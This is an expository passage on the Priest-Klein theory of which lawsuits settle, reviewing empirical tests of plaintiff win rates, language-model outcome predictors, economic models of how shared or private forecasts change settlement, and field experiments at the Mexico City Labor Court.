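Priest and Klein tested their model on litigation data from Cook County, Illinois. Where plaintiffs' win rates differed from 50%, Priest and Klein often suggested that unequal stakes were the reason. They may well be right, but an explanation offered after seeing the results is weaker evidence for the model than a prediction made beforehand.

Later studies found many more departures from the predicted 50% win rate. In 1990, Theodore Eisenberg compared win rates across US federal districts and types of case. He rejected the hypothesis because the rates did not fit chance variation around 50%. In Japan, Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato found that plaintiffs won about 80% of suits over fatal car accidents. They looked for reasons why this could still fit the model, such as unequal costs or different attitudes to risk.

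In a 1995 study, Joel Waldfogel instead tested whether win rates approach 50% as trials become rarer. He calculated trial rates and win rates for federal cases by judge and type of case. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about 10% of cases were tried, but win rates were often far above or below 50% where trials were common. Klerman and Lee regard this as evidence for the fifty-percent limit hypothesis. Random variation would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because win rates vary more when they are calculated from fewer trials.

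In 1998, Waldfogel compared rulings made early in a lawsuit with those made late. If private information caused most trials, the better-informed side should win a growing share of the remaining cases as others settled. He found that win rates moved toward 50% instead.

But the trial rate is only a rough guide to how well the parties can predict outcomes. If most defendants in one kind of debt case had no defense and no money to offer in settlement, few of these cases would settle and plaintiffs would win nearly all of them, even if both sides knew the outcome in advance. Comparing this group with another that settles more often could produce Waldfogel's pattern without any difference in prediction error.

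Chang and Hubbard ran a similar test on about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. Taiwan is a useful comparison because it has no US-style discovery, far fewer litigants have lawyers, and fewer than 25% of cases settle. They could also measure the amount at stake consistently, which is rarely possible with US data. They found support for the Priest-Klein model, including its 50% prediction, and evidence against the idea that private information pushes win rates away from 50% as trials become rarer. They call these results "strongly suggestive" but not conclusive.

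Their definition of settlement allows another explanation. It includes cases that plaintiffs withdrew, because parties who want to keep a settlement confidential can end a suit this way. But plaintiffs also withdraw when they realize they are likely to lose. In a category where plaintiffs would win fewer than half of all cases if every case were tried, withdrawing the weakest would bring their win rate closer to 50% even if nobody settled.

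Klerman and Lee list the published version of Chang and Hubbard's Taiwanese study among studies of whether plaintiffs win half of trials, and say that nearly all such studies find they do not. This is compatible with Chang and Hubbard's main result, because win rates may approach 50% as trials become rarer and still be far from 50% in a country where at least three-quarters of cases do not settle.

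The way win rates vary with trial rates gives the limit hypothesis some support, although nobody has measured the prediction error that should cause the pattern. The bias hypothesis applies only when the stakes are equal, and it has hardly had a fair test. The stakes were probably unequal in the medieval cases, whose verdicts seem to contradict it. Leaving dropped cases aside, juries found 52% of defendants guilty as charged overall but only 37% in cases pursued to trial, which is further from 50%.

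### Unequal stakes

A medieval defendant who lost usually owed a fine to the king, and the prosecutor received none of it. Klerman describes one man, Ivo Quarel, who had attacked and kidnapped his accuser and had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money. Both the medieval and the malpractice data fit the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, which predicts that defendants with more to lose than the other side will win most trials.

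Models based on private information make the same prediction. Defendants generally know whether they committed the crime, and doctors may know more than their patients about what went wrong. Klerman concludes that his results are consistent with either explanation.

The theft cases in his data show that trial results alone can easily mislead a researcher. Juries convicted in 56% of the theft trials, although defendants probably had more at stake. The usual test would count this as evidence against Priest and Klein. But 75% of the defendants who had settled were guilty, so the selection was in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

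Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller carried out a broader test in 1996, using regressions on many types of case to find out what explained win rates other than 50%. According to Klerman and Lee, the plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower when defendants had more at stake, and this result was only borderline significant. Most of the other explanations that Kessler, Meites and Miller tested did better, including private information and disputes over the amount of damages instead of liability.

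The evidence for the asymmetric stakes hypothesis is modest. The effect is usually in the predicted direction, but researchers have had to guess the stakes from the type of case, and a poor guess could as easily hide a large effect as create a false one.

### What win rates reveal about cases and judges

Under the no inferences hypothesis, a change in the quality of the cases that people bring should not change the win rate at trial. Klerman and Lee know of only one article that tests this directly, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's 1995 study of employment discrimination suits. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, and are therefore more likely to sue even when their case is weak. If selection fully offset these weaker cases, plaintiffs would win as often in a recession as at other times, but they won less often.

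A recession could also affect settlement directly, for instance by leaving employers less money to offer. The fall in the win rate might then be weak evidence of any change in the quality of the suits. But the strong form of the hypothesis would still be wrong, because it holds that such circumstances don't affect the win rate.

Studies of judges lead to the same conclusion. Klerman and Lee note that many of these studies have linked outcomes to a judge's race, gender or appointing president. If parties knew their judge and adjusted their settlements completely, plaintiffs would win equally often before every judge. Either the parties adjust incompletely or they don't know enough about the judge, and in both cases win rates contain some information about the judge.

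The direct evidence against the no inferences hypothesis is thin, but it agrees with Klerman and Lee's argument that selection is only partial.

### Testing for close cases with calibrated forecasts

A 50% win rate does not show that the cases were close, because half might have been certain wins and the other half certain losses. Stiglitz proposes a more direct test. If a model gives well-calibrated probabilities before the court rules, researchers can see whether those probabilities cluster near 50%.

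The probabilities come from his model of the justices' votes, a version of Llama 3.1 (an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters) that he trained further on the 2010 through 2023 terms. He kept the 2024 term for testing. A simulation combines the model's estimates for the individual justices into a probability that the Court will reverse the lower court's decision.

The test term contained 56 cases, and the Court reversed in 41 of them. Always predicting a reversal would have been right 73% of the time. The model predicted 46 cases correctly (82%), five more than this rule would have.

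The average predicted chance of reversal was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein. He attributes the shift from 50% to 65% to the Court's own choice of cases, since the justices are more likely to review a decision they want to reverse.

However, a poorly informed model could produce a similar pattern. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual cases and gave each a 73% chance of reversal would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole term. None of the forecasts would have been near 0% or 100%, even if the lawyers involved could have predicted every result.

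More generally, let q be the model's forecast and p the probability that a better-informed observer would give. If both are calibrated and the observer knows everything the model does, then

Var(p) = Var(q) + the average variance of p among cases that look the same to the model

The last term can't be negative, so the better-informed probabilities are at least as spread out as the model's. Forecasts clustered in the middle therefore show that the model was uncertain, but not that the parties were.

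Stiglitz's model predicted outcomes better than a constant guess. The mean squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes was 0.16, compared with about 0.20 for giving every case a 73% chance. But most of the variation in outcomes remained unexplained. With an average of 65%, the variance of the outcomes would be 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The variance of the forecasts was 0.15², or about 0.02, roughly a tenth of that. The rest could come from real uncertainty about the law or from information that the model lacked.

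The cases also seem to have been more predictable than the forecasts implied. If the forecasts followed the bell curve that Stiglitz fits to them, the model gave its predicted outcomes an average probability of about 68%. It should have been right in about 38 of the 56 cases, but it was right in 46. It was also right every time it gave an outcome a probability of at least 75%. The sample is small, but the gap is more than two standard deviations, which suggests that the forecasts were too close to 50%.

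Another problem is that Priest and Klein's theory concerns what the parties believe while they can still settle, but Stiglitz's forecasts use transcripts of the oral arguments, which take place shortly before the justices decide. When he trained a version without the transcripts, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly worse than always predicting a reversal. He explains that the model tends to predict reversal when it has little information about a case. Even with the transcripts, it correctly predicted only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously upheld the lower court.

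The Court's choice of cases may explain the scarcity of lopsided cases as well as the shift to 65%. The justices have little reason to hear a plainly hopeless appeal, so few would appear on their docket even if no one ever settled. Many criminal and constitutional cases also don't involve a sum of money over which the parties could compromise. The test term therefore cannot show whether the parties or the justices removed the lopsided cases.

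Stiglitz's results so far are compatible with the Priest-Klein model but provide little evidence for it. He suggests that researchers could learn more by building a predictive model that uses only information available in all appeals, then comparing its forecasts for cases that ended in the appeals courts with those for cases that went on to the Supreme Court.

### Forecasts for ordinary lawsuits

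In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary lawsuits, including those that settled. Their random sample of 102,721 cases came from state and federal courts in 12 US states and included suits begun from 1996 to 2022. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and the other 34% settled.

The researchers used a language model to extract information from 835,190 filings and court orders. For each document, the software found earlier cases with similar records and calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. A second model combined this win rate with other information, such as the types of parties and the judge's record, to estimate the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest, using only documents filed before the outcome.

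The forecasts were correct 61% of the time, while always guessing a settlement would have been correct 45% of the time. These figures count each document separately, so a case with ten filings has ten times the weight of a case with one. This may be why settlement was the best fixed guess in the test data even though plaintiff losses were more common in the full sample. About one forecast in twenty put the probability of a win or a loss above 90%, and 95% to 97% of those were correct.

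Extra information helped surprisingly little. A simpler model that used only basic facts about the case and the parties was 58% accurate. Adding the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and law firms improved the forecasts for fairly clear cases but not for the most uncertain ones. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean that the law does not settle those cases, or that the decisive facts are not in the court record.

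To measure how uncertain each forecast was, they calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here the pᵢ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give an entropy of 0.80.

Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for documents filed at the start of a case to 0.88 for those filed latest, because the cases that were easier to predict ended sooner. The cases that lasted longest had been hard to predict from the first filing. Among cases with the same total number of documents, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84, which gives little sign that lawsuits become less predictable over time.

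Lera and colleagues see this as a version of Priest-Klein selection that operates throughout a lawsuit. It does show that the cases still open after several years differ from all the cases filed, but bargaining may have little to do with the difference, because easy cases can also end early by default or dismissal.

Their results by case type show how much the choice of population matters. Tort cases were the most predictable, whereas Waldfogel had inferred from trial and win rates that outcomes were more uncertain in tort than in contract or property cases. Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while their results cover all filed cases. Both findings could be right if the tort cases that are easy to predict rarely reach trial.

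Settlement was most common when the forecast's uncertainty, measured by entropy, was low to moderate. More than half of the documents in that range came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter of those with the most certain forecasts and about a third of those with the least certain. Priest and Klein would predict the lower rate among the least certain forecasts. The low rate among the most certain is harder to explain, because two sides who can both foresee the result should find it easy to settle. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these cases were never seriously contested. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge may quickly dismiss a very weak claim.

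They also warn that part of the peak follows from their measure, because the chance of settlement is one of the probabilities used to calculate entropy. At maximum entropy, the model gives a win, a loss and a settlement a probability of one third each, so about a third of those cases should settle if the forecasts are calibrated. Nearly all of the most confident forecasts are for a win or a loss, so few of those cases should settle. Settlement can therefore peak between these extremes, regardless of what the parties think of their chances.

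Entropy can also be low for a close dispute. If the model gives an 80% chance of settlement and a 10% chance each of a win and a loss, the entropy is only 0.64. Yet by the same predictions, the two sides are equally likely to win if they don't settle. Priest and Klein expect this kind of dispute to go to trial, but entropy ranks it among the more predictable ones.

Errors in the outcome data may make the settlement rate in clear cases look lower than it is. When a settlement appears in the court record only as a dismissal, the researchers count it as a loss for the plaintiff. Some confident predictions of a loss may therefore seem correct even though the plaintiff received a payment.

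Lera and colleagues propose repeating the analysis with a measure based only on the relative chances of a win and a loss, and separating trials from defaults and other rulings. This would be a much better test of whether close disputes are the most likely to go to trial. So far, the evidence shows that hard cases stay in court longer, but it does not show that disagreement over close cases is the reason.

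## How an outcome predictor could change which disputes settle

If disputes go to trial because the two sides disagree about who will win, a predictor that gives both the same forecast should lead to more settlements. But sometimes only one side has a forecast, and a side that pays for one can withhold an unfavorable result. In economic models of settlement, the predictor's effect differs across these situations, and in one of them it causes additional trials.

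### Both sides see the same forecast

Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $1 million. Casey and Niblett (2025), in *Problems with Probability*, expect them to settle for about $800,000 and save the expense of going to court.

A shared forecast affects the Priest-Klein model in two ways. If the forecast is better than the parties' own judgment, it lowers their prediction error, σ. It also makes their errors more alike, because a mistake in the forecast misleads both of them. If the correlation between their errors is r, the standard deviation of the difference between their estimates is

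σ√(2(1 − r))

This is 1.41σ when the errors are independent and 0.45σ when r is 0.9.

The effect on trials can be large even if σ doesn't change. In the earlier example with $100,000 at stake, the parties went to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeded the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than 20 percentage points. That requires the plaintiff's estimate of the facts to be at least 0.51σ above the defendant's. At most 36% of disputes meet this condition if the two sides' errors are independent, and at most 13% do if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

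The parties may even settle because of a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a driver was doing 32 mph in a 30 mph zone, so the injured plaintiff would win in court. The plaintiff estimates the speed at 37 mph and the driver estimates it at 27, each with a typical error of 5 mph. The plaintiff therefore sees a 92% chance of winning, while the driver puts that chance at 27%, and they go to trial. Now suppose both see a forecast equivalent to an estimate of 24 mph, and each gives it three times as much weight as their own estimate. Their new estimates are about 27 and 25 mph. If the forecast's typical error is also 5 mph, they now put the plaintiff's chance at 24% and 9%. At the costs in the earlier example, they settle for between about $14,000 and $19,000, although a court would have awarded $100,000.

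Correlated errors also weaken the case for a 50% win rate, because the rate approaches 50% only if the errors shrink, not if they merely become identical. In the earlier example of 1,000 accidents, if σ stays at 5 mph while the correlation approaches 1, trials become extremely rare, but the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches about 32%. The few disputes that still go to trial are those that both sides place close to the speed limit. Because the two sides share the same error, the true speeds can be well above or below the limit, and more are below it because slower speeds were more common in the example.

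A shared forecast could also lead more plaintiffs to drop weak claims without any payment. If it shows that a trial would cost the plaintiff more than she can expect to win, the defendant can refuse to settle.

Casey and Niblett focus mainly on what would happen if courts used the forecasts too. If a judge always ruled for the side with the higher predicted chance of winning, the claim with an 80% chance would settle for close to $1 million, and a claim with a 20% chance would be worth nothing. The predictor would then change a dispute's value by changing how the court decides it, even if the parties already agreed on the original odds.

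### Only one side sees the forecast

A defendant with its own predictor has what economists call private information, meaning facts bearing on the outcome that the other side lacks. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how this imbalance can prevent a settlement. In his model, the less informed side makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the dispute goes to trial if the other side refuses.

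Suppose the award would be 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. Half the defendants have an 80% chance of losing and the other half have a 20% chance. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, everyone puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%. Each defendant then expects a trial to cost 60 (50 for the expected award and 10 for its own expenses), so the plaintiff can demand 60 and every dispute settles.

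Now suppose that a predictor tells each defendant which group it is in, but the plaintiff doesn't see the forecast. A defendant facing a strong claim will pay up to 90 to avoid a trial, and one facing a weak claim will pay up to 30. The plaintiff could demand 30, which every defendant would accept. But if she demands 90, she gets 90 from half the defendants and goes to trial against the others, where she can expect 20 minus her costs of 10. She then averages 50, so she does better by demanding 90. The weaker half of the claims goes to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of these trials, compared with the 50% they would win if every dispute were tried.

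The disputes that go to trial are lopsided ones that favor the informed side, whereas Priest and Klein expect lopsided disputes to settle. If the plaintiff has the predictor and the defendant makes the offer, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. The defendant offers 10, only plaintiffs with weak claims accept, and plaintiffs win 80% of the trials.

Which disputes settle also depends on the share of claims that are strong. If fewer than a quarter of the claims in the first example were strong, the plaintiff would do better to demand 30 from every defendant. All the disputes would then settle, even though the defendants knew more than she did.

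In other models, the informed side makes the offer, and the offer reveals something about the strength of the case. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde developed the best-known version in 1986. Klerman and colleagues explain that in this version the chance of a trial rises steadily as the case becomes more favorable to the informed side, with no sharp line between the disputes that settle and those that don't.

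According to Klerman and Lee, Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often at trial. But this does not fix the win rate. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) proved that plaintiffs can win any share of trials in a simple model where one side is better informed. Whatever that share is, the share of settled disputes they would have won had those gone to trial can be any other number.

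Suppose instead that half the defendants in the example have a 90% chance of losing and the other half have a 60% chance. The plaintiff's best demand is then 100. The claims with a 60% chance go to trial, so plaintiffs win 60% of trials even though the defendants are better informed. If the 60% chance is lowered to 50%, plaintiffs win 50% of trials. A researcher who saw only that figure might take it as support for Priest and Klein, although the informed defendants had settled the stronger claims and taken only the weaker ones to trial.

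The win rate can still provide evidence about the law. Klerman and Lee showed in 2014 that the no inferences hypothesis fails in these models too. If a new rule raised defendants' chances of losing from 80% to 90% in one group and from 20% to 30% in the other, the weaker claims would still go to trial, but plaintiffs would win 30% of them instead of 20%.

It is less clear who would gain from a private predictor. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) consider a group of claims that look the same to a defendant until software separates the stronger from the weaker. The defendant then fights the weaker claims and settles the rest. Engstrom and Gelbach conclude that the defendant gains at the expense of the plaintiffs with weaker claims and that nobody else is affected. However, they call the broader idea that such tools help their users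 an intuition that needs more research.

Their conclusion depends on plaintiffs making the same demands as before. In the first example, plaintiffs demand 60. Defendants facing strong claims accept, and the others go to trial at an average cost to them of 30, so the defendants' average cost falls from 60 to 45. If plaintiffs find out about the predictor and raise their demand to 90, the defendants' average cost returns to 60 and they gain nothing from the predictor. The plaintiffs' average return is then 50 instead of 60, because they bear the whole cost of the extra trials.

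Information in real disputes is rarely so one-sided. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a fired employee who sues for discrimination. She may know more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer may know more about how her work compared with her colleagues' work, but each knows something about both. When both sides have partial and overlapping information, close disputes are again the most likely to go to trial in most versions of their model. A predictor would change this pattern most if it gave one side information that the other couldn't get elsewhere. A forecast of how a judge usually rules would make less difference if the opposing lawyer had appeared before that judge for twenty years.

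### Buying a forecast and choosing whether to show it

A plaintiff with a favorable forecast has a reason to show it to the defendant. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models what happens when she can choose whether to show it. In his model, a company sells forecasts that are always right. The buyer can prove what the forecast was, and the other side knows whether anyone bought one. When the parties settle, they split the savings equally.

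Suppose again that the award would be 100 and both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, but that a trial would cost the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 5. The plaintiff expects to gain 20 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose 55. Without a forecast, they settle halfway between those amounts, for 37.5.

If the plaintiff buys a forecast and it predicts a win, she shows it to the defendant and they settle for 87.5. If it predicts a loss, she keeps it to herself. But the defendant knows that she would have shown him a predicted win, so he infers that the forecast was a loss and refuses to pay, just as he would have if she had shown it to him. She then won't spend 30 on a trial she knows she will lose.

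On average, the plaintiff would receive 43.75 with the forecast, 6.25 more than without it. She gains because her higher trial costs, which weaken her bargaining position, now hurt her only when she has a winning case. But her gain comes entirely from the defendant, so the two sides together gain nothing by paying for a forecast. If the price is 4, they do better to settle for 41.75 without buying one and share the saving. The 4.25 increase in the settlement comes from the option to buy a forecast. If both sides had the same trial costs, neither would pay anything for one.

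Gans suggests that vendors would therefore do better to sell subscriptions than forecasts for single cases. A law firm choosing a subscription doesn't yet know which side of a future case it will be on. He notes that legal technology companies already sell their products by subscription.

The result changes when the two sides start with different views. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 30%, with the same costs. The judgments they expect differ by 40, which is more than the 35 in costs that a settlement would save, so without a forecast they go to trial. Both sides want a forecast because each expects it to support their view. It is worth 21.25 to the plaintiff and 8.75 to the defendant, so at a price of 15 only the plaintiff buys it. Depending on the prediction, she then settles for 87.5 or drops the case, and there is no trial.

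Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, which makes disagreement about the likely outcome more likely to end in a trial. With an award of 100 and costs of 10 for each side, if each side pays its own costs, the case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 points above the defendant's estimate of that chance. Under the English rule, a gap of 17 points is enough. Gans finds that this rule raises the most someone would pay for a forecast if the parties would settle without one, and lowers it if they would go to trial.

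No available predictor is always right. Stiglitz's model, for instance, was right in 82% of Supreme Court cases. Gans argues that an imperfect forecast would sell for less but that his main results would still hold. The result about trials seems less likely to hold with an imperfect forecast than he suggests.

Two parties can trust the same forecast equally and still disagree by enough to go to trial. Suppose the same plaintiff and defendant, who put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 70% and 30%, both accept that a forecast is right 82% of the time, whichever side deserves to win. If it predicts a win for the plaintiff, each should multiply the odds of that result by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The plaintiff's estimate rises to 91% and the defendant's to 66%, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 25. If a trial would cost each side 10% of the amount at stake, they still go to trial, because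 the gap is larger than their combined costs of 20%. A forecast with 90% accuracy would narrow the gap to 16 points, and they would settle.

Silence may also reveal less than Gans assumes. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that a plaintiff may be unable to tell whether a silent defendant has used the software. A subscription makes this uncertainty more likely, because the other side doesn't see a separate purchase for each case.

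For example, suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a 50% chance of winning, and half of them run a perfect forecast. The 25 whose forecast predicts a win disclose it. The other 75 stay silent. They include 25 whose forecast predicts a loss and 50 who ran no forecast, half of whom would win. Silence therefore lowers a plaintiff's apparent chance from 50% to 33%, not to zero. The defendant can't tell a plaintiff with a bad forecast from one who never ran a forecast, so some plaintiffs again know something the defendant doesn't.

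Gans also leaves out private facts about the dispute itself. An employer may know about a damaging email that appears in no court record. A forecast based on those records would not reveal it, so a plaintiff who relied on the forecast could settle for too little.

### Lawyers, distrust and new claims

These models treat each side as one person who weighs the odds, but a lawyer's interests can differ from the client's. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) reports that the median jury award in a US car accident case was $17,000 in 2005. A lawyer who works for a share of the award would have earned about $5,500. A forecast that raised the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 80% would add only about $1,650 to the expected fee, which may not justify preparing for a trial. Some firms that handle large numbers of injury claims can't take cases to trial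 at all, so their clients will probably settle whatever the forecast is. A defense lawyer who charges by the hour has the opposite incentive, because an early settlement ends the work.

People may also believe a forecast only when it favors them. Suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 50% and then see a forecast of 80%. If the plaintiff accepts it and the defendant dismisses it, their estimates are now 30 points apart. With an award of 100 and trial costs of 10 each, they would have settled without the forecast but now go to trial.

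Some professionals distrust these products. *AI and Predicting Settlement*, a post on a dispute resolution blog, is "profoundly skeptical" of a company that offered to predict whether a lawsuit would go to trial. The post also raises the possibility that forecasts could be self-fulfilling. For example, a lawyer who reads that a case will almost certainly settle might put off preparing for trial and then have to accept a poor offer.

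Forecasts can also affect disputes before anyone sues. Someone who thought a claim was hopeless may file it after seeing a 30% chance of winning, while someone who expected better odds may drop a claim after seeing the same forecast. If forecasts lead to more suits overall, the number of trials can rise even if a larger share of suits settles. For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 suits go to trial, a rate of 4%. If forecasts add 500 suits and the rate falls to 3%, there will be 45 trials.

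The effect on win rates depends on who the new plaintiffs are. Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assumed that individuals vary more than companies in how costly they find it to sue. Among more than 200,000 federal civil suits, individual plaintiffs had higher trial rates and lower win rates than companies, as the model predicted. If cheap forecasts mainly encourage people who enjoy litigation, courts may see more weak claims that are hard to settle. If forecasts mainly reassure cautious people with good claims, the new suits could be stronger than existing ones.

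Which disputes settle also depends on which cases lawyers take. Charlotte Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023) describes how Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer, discovered by accident that some of his clients had claims for unpaid wages. He built one of the country's busiest practices in that field. A predictor might help other lawyers find neglected claims without relying on luck.

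A predictor might also lead lawyers to reject unusual cases. Alexander discusses a 2005 case in which a California woman sought child support from her former partner, another woman, for twins conceived by artificial insemination. No California court had decided such a case, and the statute referred only to a mother and a father. The state's supreme court ruled that the partner had to pay. Alexander doubts that a predictor trained on earlier cases would have given the claim much chance of success. If lawyers had relied on that prediction, the case might never have reached a court.

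Lawyers selected cases this way before they had software. Alexander and her colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving away from discrimination claims and toward wage claims, which are easier to prove. As a result, even some people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. Alexander considers it an open question whether predictors would make this worse, because a lawyer with a reliable supply of safe cases could afford to take on a greater number of risky ones.

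### Frequent and one-time litigants

An insurer may handle thousands of similar claims a year, while an injured driver may make only one in a lifetime. The insurer can spread the cost of a predictor over all its cases and has records of past settlements that outsiders can't see. Engstrom and Engstrom expect this to give frequent litigants a growing advantage.

Court records are expensive to collect even when they are public. Engstrom and Gelbach estimated in 2020 that a litigant who needed three documents from each of 20,000 federal cases might pay $90,000 in fees, before hiring anyone to analyze them. The records would still leave out most settlement amounts. Chatbots have since made rough forecasts cheap, but they don't give an injured driver access to an insurer's files.

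Colossus, a program that insurers have used since the 1990s, is an example of such an advantage. An adjuster enters details of the injury, the treatment, the claimant's lawyer and other facts, and the program recommends a settlement range. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's approval to offer an amount outside that range. A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that the insurer Allstate paid about 20% less on claims it assessed with Colossus.

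That figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from better predictions. McKinsey had helped design the program it was reviewing, and critics allege that some insurers adjusted the software to produce low offers. Such offers should lead to more trials if claimants can afford to refuse them. Engstrom and Engstrom report that injury lawyers have not rejected low offers in large numbers, partly because trials pay so poorly. McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law." Colossus may therefore have changed what claimants receive more than which claims go to trial.

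Walmart has worked with a law firm and a technology company to develop tools closer to the outcome predictors in the models. The tools reportedly estimate the result and cost of employment disputes and slip-and-fall claims. Engstrom and Engstrom argue that a company with such tools can settle strong claims early and fight weak ones to the end, a pattern they call the "litigation of losers." The private-information example gives the same result when only the defendant can tell strong claims from weak ones.

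The effects could extend to later cases. Judges in many states compare damages with past awards for similar injuries. If courts mostly decide weak claims, these awards will tend to be low, which reduces what later plaintiffs can expect from a trial or a settlement. Plaintiffs' win rate in federal cases that ended in a judgment fell from 70% in 1985 to 40% or less in recent decades, but outcome predictors can explain little of this decline. Engstrom and Engstrom list many other possible causes, including changes in the law and in the kinds of cases people bring.

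They also acknowledge limits to the advantage. A defendant with private information will sometimes share it to avoid an expensive trial, and one-time litigants can hire lawyers who know what similar claims are worth.

Court rules could also force a party to share its forecast. In US law, the work product doctrine generally protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation from disclosure to the other side. Engstrom and Gelbach suggest that this protection may be weaker for a highly automated tool that requires little legal judgment to use. If judges ordered companies to hand over their forecasts, the parties would move from the second situation to the first, and some disputes that would have gone to trial because of private forecasts might settle. Companies might also stop running forecasts if they could be forced to disclose them.

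The table below compares each situation with the same disputes without a forecast. It leaves out new claims, lawyers' incentives and selective distrust, any of which could reverse the predicted change.

| Situation | Trial rate | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial | Closeness of tried cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a forecast that reduces their errors | Falls | Approaches 50% if errors become very small and stakes are equal | Closer |
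| Both sides see a forecast that only makes their errors more alike | Falls | No general move toward 50% | Close in the parties' view, but not always in fact |
| Only the defendant sees it | Can rise if the parties would otherwise have agreed | Below the rate for all disputes | Lopsided cases that favor the defendant |
| Only the plaintiff sees it | Can rise if the parties would otherwise have agreed | Above the rate for all disputes | Lopsided cases that favor the plaintiff |
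| One side can buy a perfect forecast, and the other would know | Falls to zero, or stays there | No trials to measure | No tried cases |
| One side buys an imperfect forecast, or can hide that it has one | Can fall or rise | Likely to shift toward the buyer if it can hide bad news | Depends on how much disagreement remains and what the buyer hides |

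## Field evidence that predictions change which cases reach judgment

The best evidence of what predictions do to real disputes comes from the Mexico City Labor Court. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports three experiments run there between 2016 and 2018. The researchers showed predictions to the parties in randomly chosen disputes and compared the results with those of other disputes. More disputes settled when the worker saw the prediction in person. It is much harder to tell how the predictions changed the mix of cases that judges later decided.

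### The court and the calculator

Dismissed workers seeking severance pay filed more than 95% of the court's suits. The law entitled most of them to at least 90 days' wages, but more than half of the workers who won a ruling collected nothing, sometimes because the employer had moved its assets or gone bankrupt. About 55% of suits settled, compared with 80% of similar suits in the United States.

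Both sides tended to expect a win. In the first experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while employers' lawyers put the workers' chance at 32%. That 47-point gap is more than twice the threshold for trial in the earlier example with $100,000 at stake.

The researchers' outcome predictor, which they called the calculator, used only facts from the start of a suit, such as the worker's wage, hours, length of service and claims. They fitted the first version to 2,158 suits from one section of the court. Workers had filed these in 2011 and 2012, and all had ended by December 2015. Judges had ruled in only 55 of them, so the researchers added 241 older suits that had ended in a ruling. For the later experiments, they used 5,005 suits from five sections.

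Each forecast fit on one sheet. One sample sheet concerns a man who earned 350 pesos a day and whose legal minimum was about 44,000 pesos. The calculator gave his suit a 65% chance of settling, for about 26,000 pesos, a 29% chance of ending with no payment because he dropped it or let it expire, and a 6% chance of reaching a ruling. His suit was worth about 18,700 pesos on average across all possible endings.

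In the first experiment, both sides received the same sheet. In the second, both saw the expected settlement, but workers were also warned how often a ruling led to no payment, and employers were warned how much winning workers had collected on average.

### Three experiments

| Experiment | Disputes | Number (with calculator) | Settled without calculator | Change with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
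| 1: March to May 2016 | Suits at any stage, one section | 636 (315) | 6.2% on the day | +5.2 points |
| 2: October 2016 to February 2017 | Suits at their first hearing, five sections | 1,096 (768) | 16.5% on the day | +3.9 points |
| 3: May 2017 to August 2018 | Workers who had not yet sued | 1,929 (925) | 38.7% within two months | +6.4 points |

The researchers randomized by case in the first experiment and by day in the other two. They compared everyone assigned to the calculator with everyone who was not. The calculator group included cases where neither side received the sheet (20% in the first experiment and 13% in the second). Including these cases keeps the comparison fair but makes the effect look smaller than it was for people who saw a forecast.

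The increases in the first and third experiments are statistically significant at the 5% level, while the increase in the second narrowly misses significance at the 10% level. The working paper's abstract describes the overall result as a doubling of settlement rates, which the journal version, Sadka et al. (2024), changes to "nearly doubles". That description fits the first experiment, but in the second the settlement rate rose by only about a quarter.

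An assistant spent about five minutes explaining each sheet. In the first experiment, the assistant also asked the parties whether they wanted to postpone the hearing for a few minutes and negotiate with a conciliator, a court employee who helps people settle. The invitation alone might have produced some of the settlements. To check, the researchers later gave other parties a leaflet that said they could settle that day with a conciliator's help but gave no forecast, and found that it had no effect.

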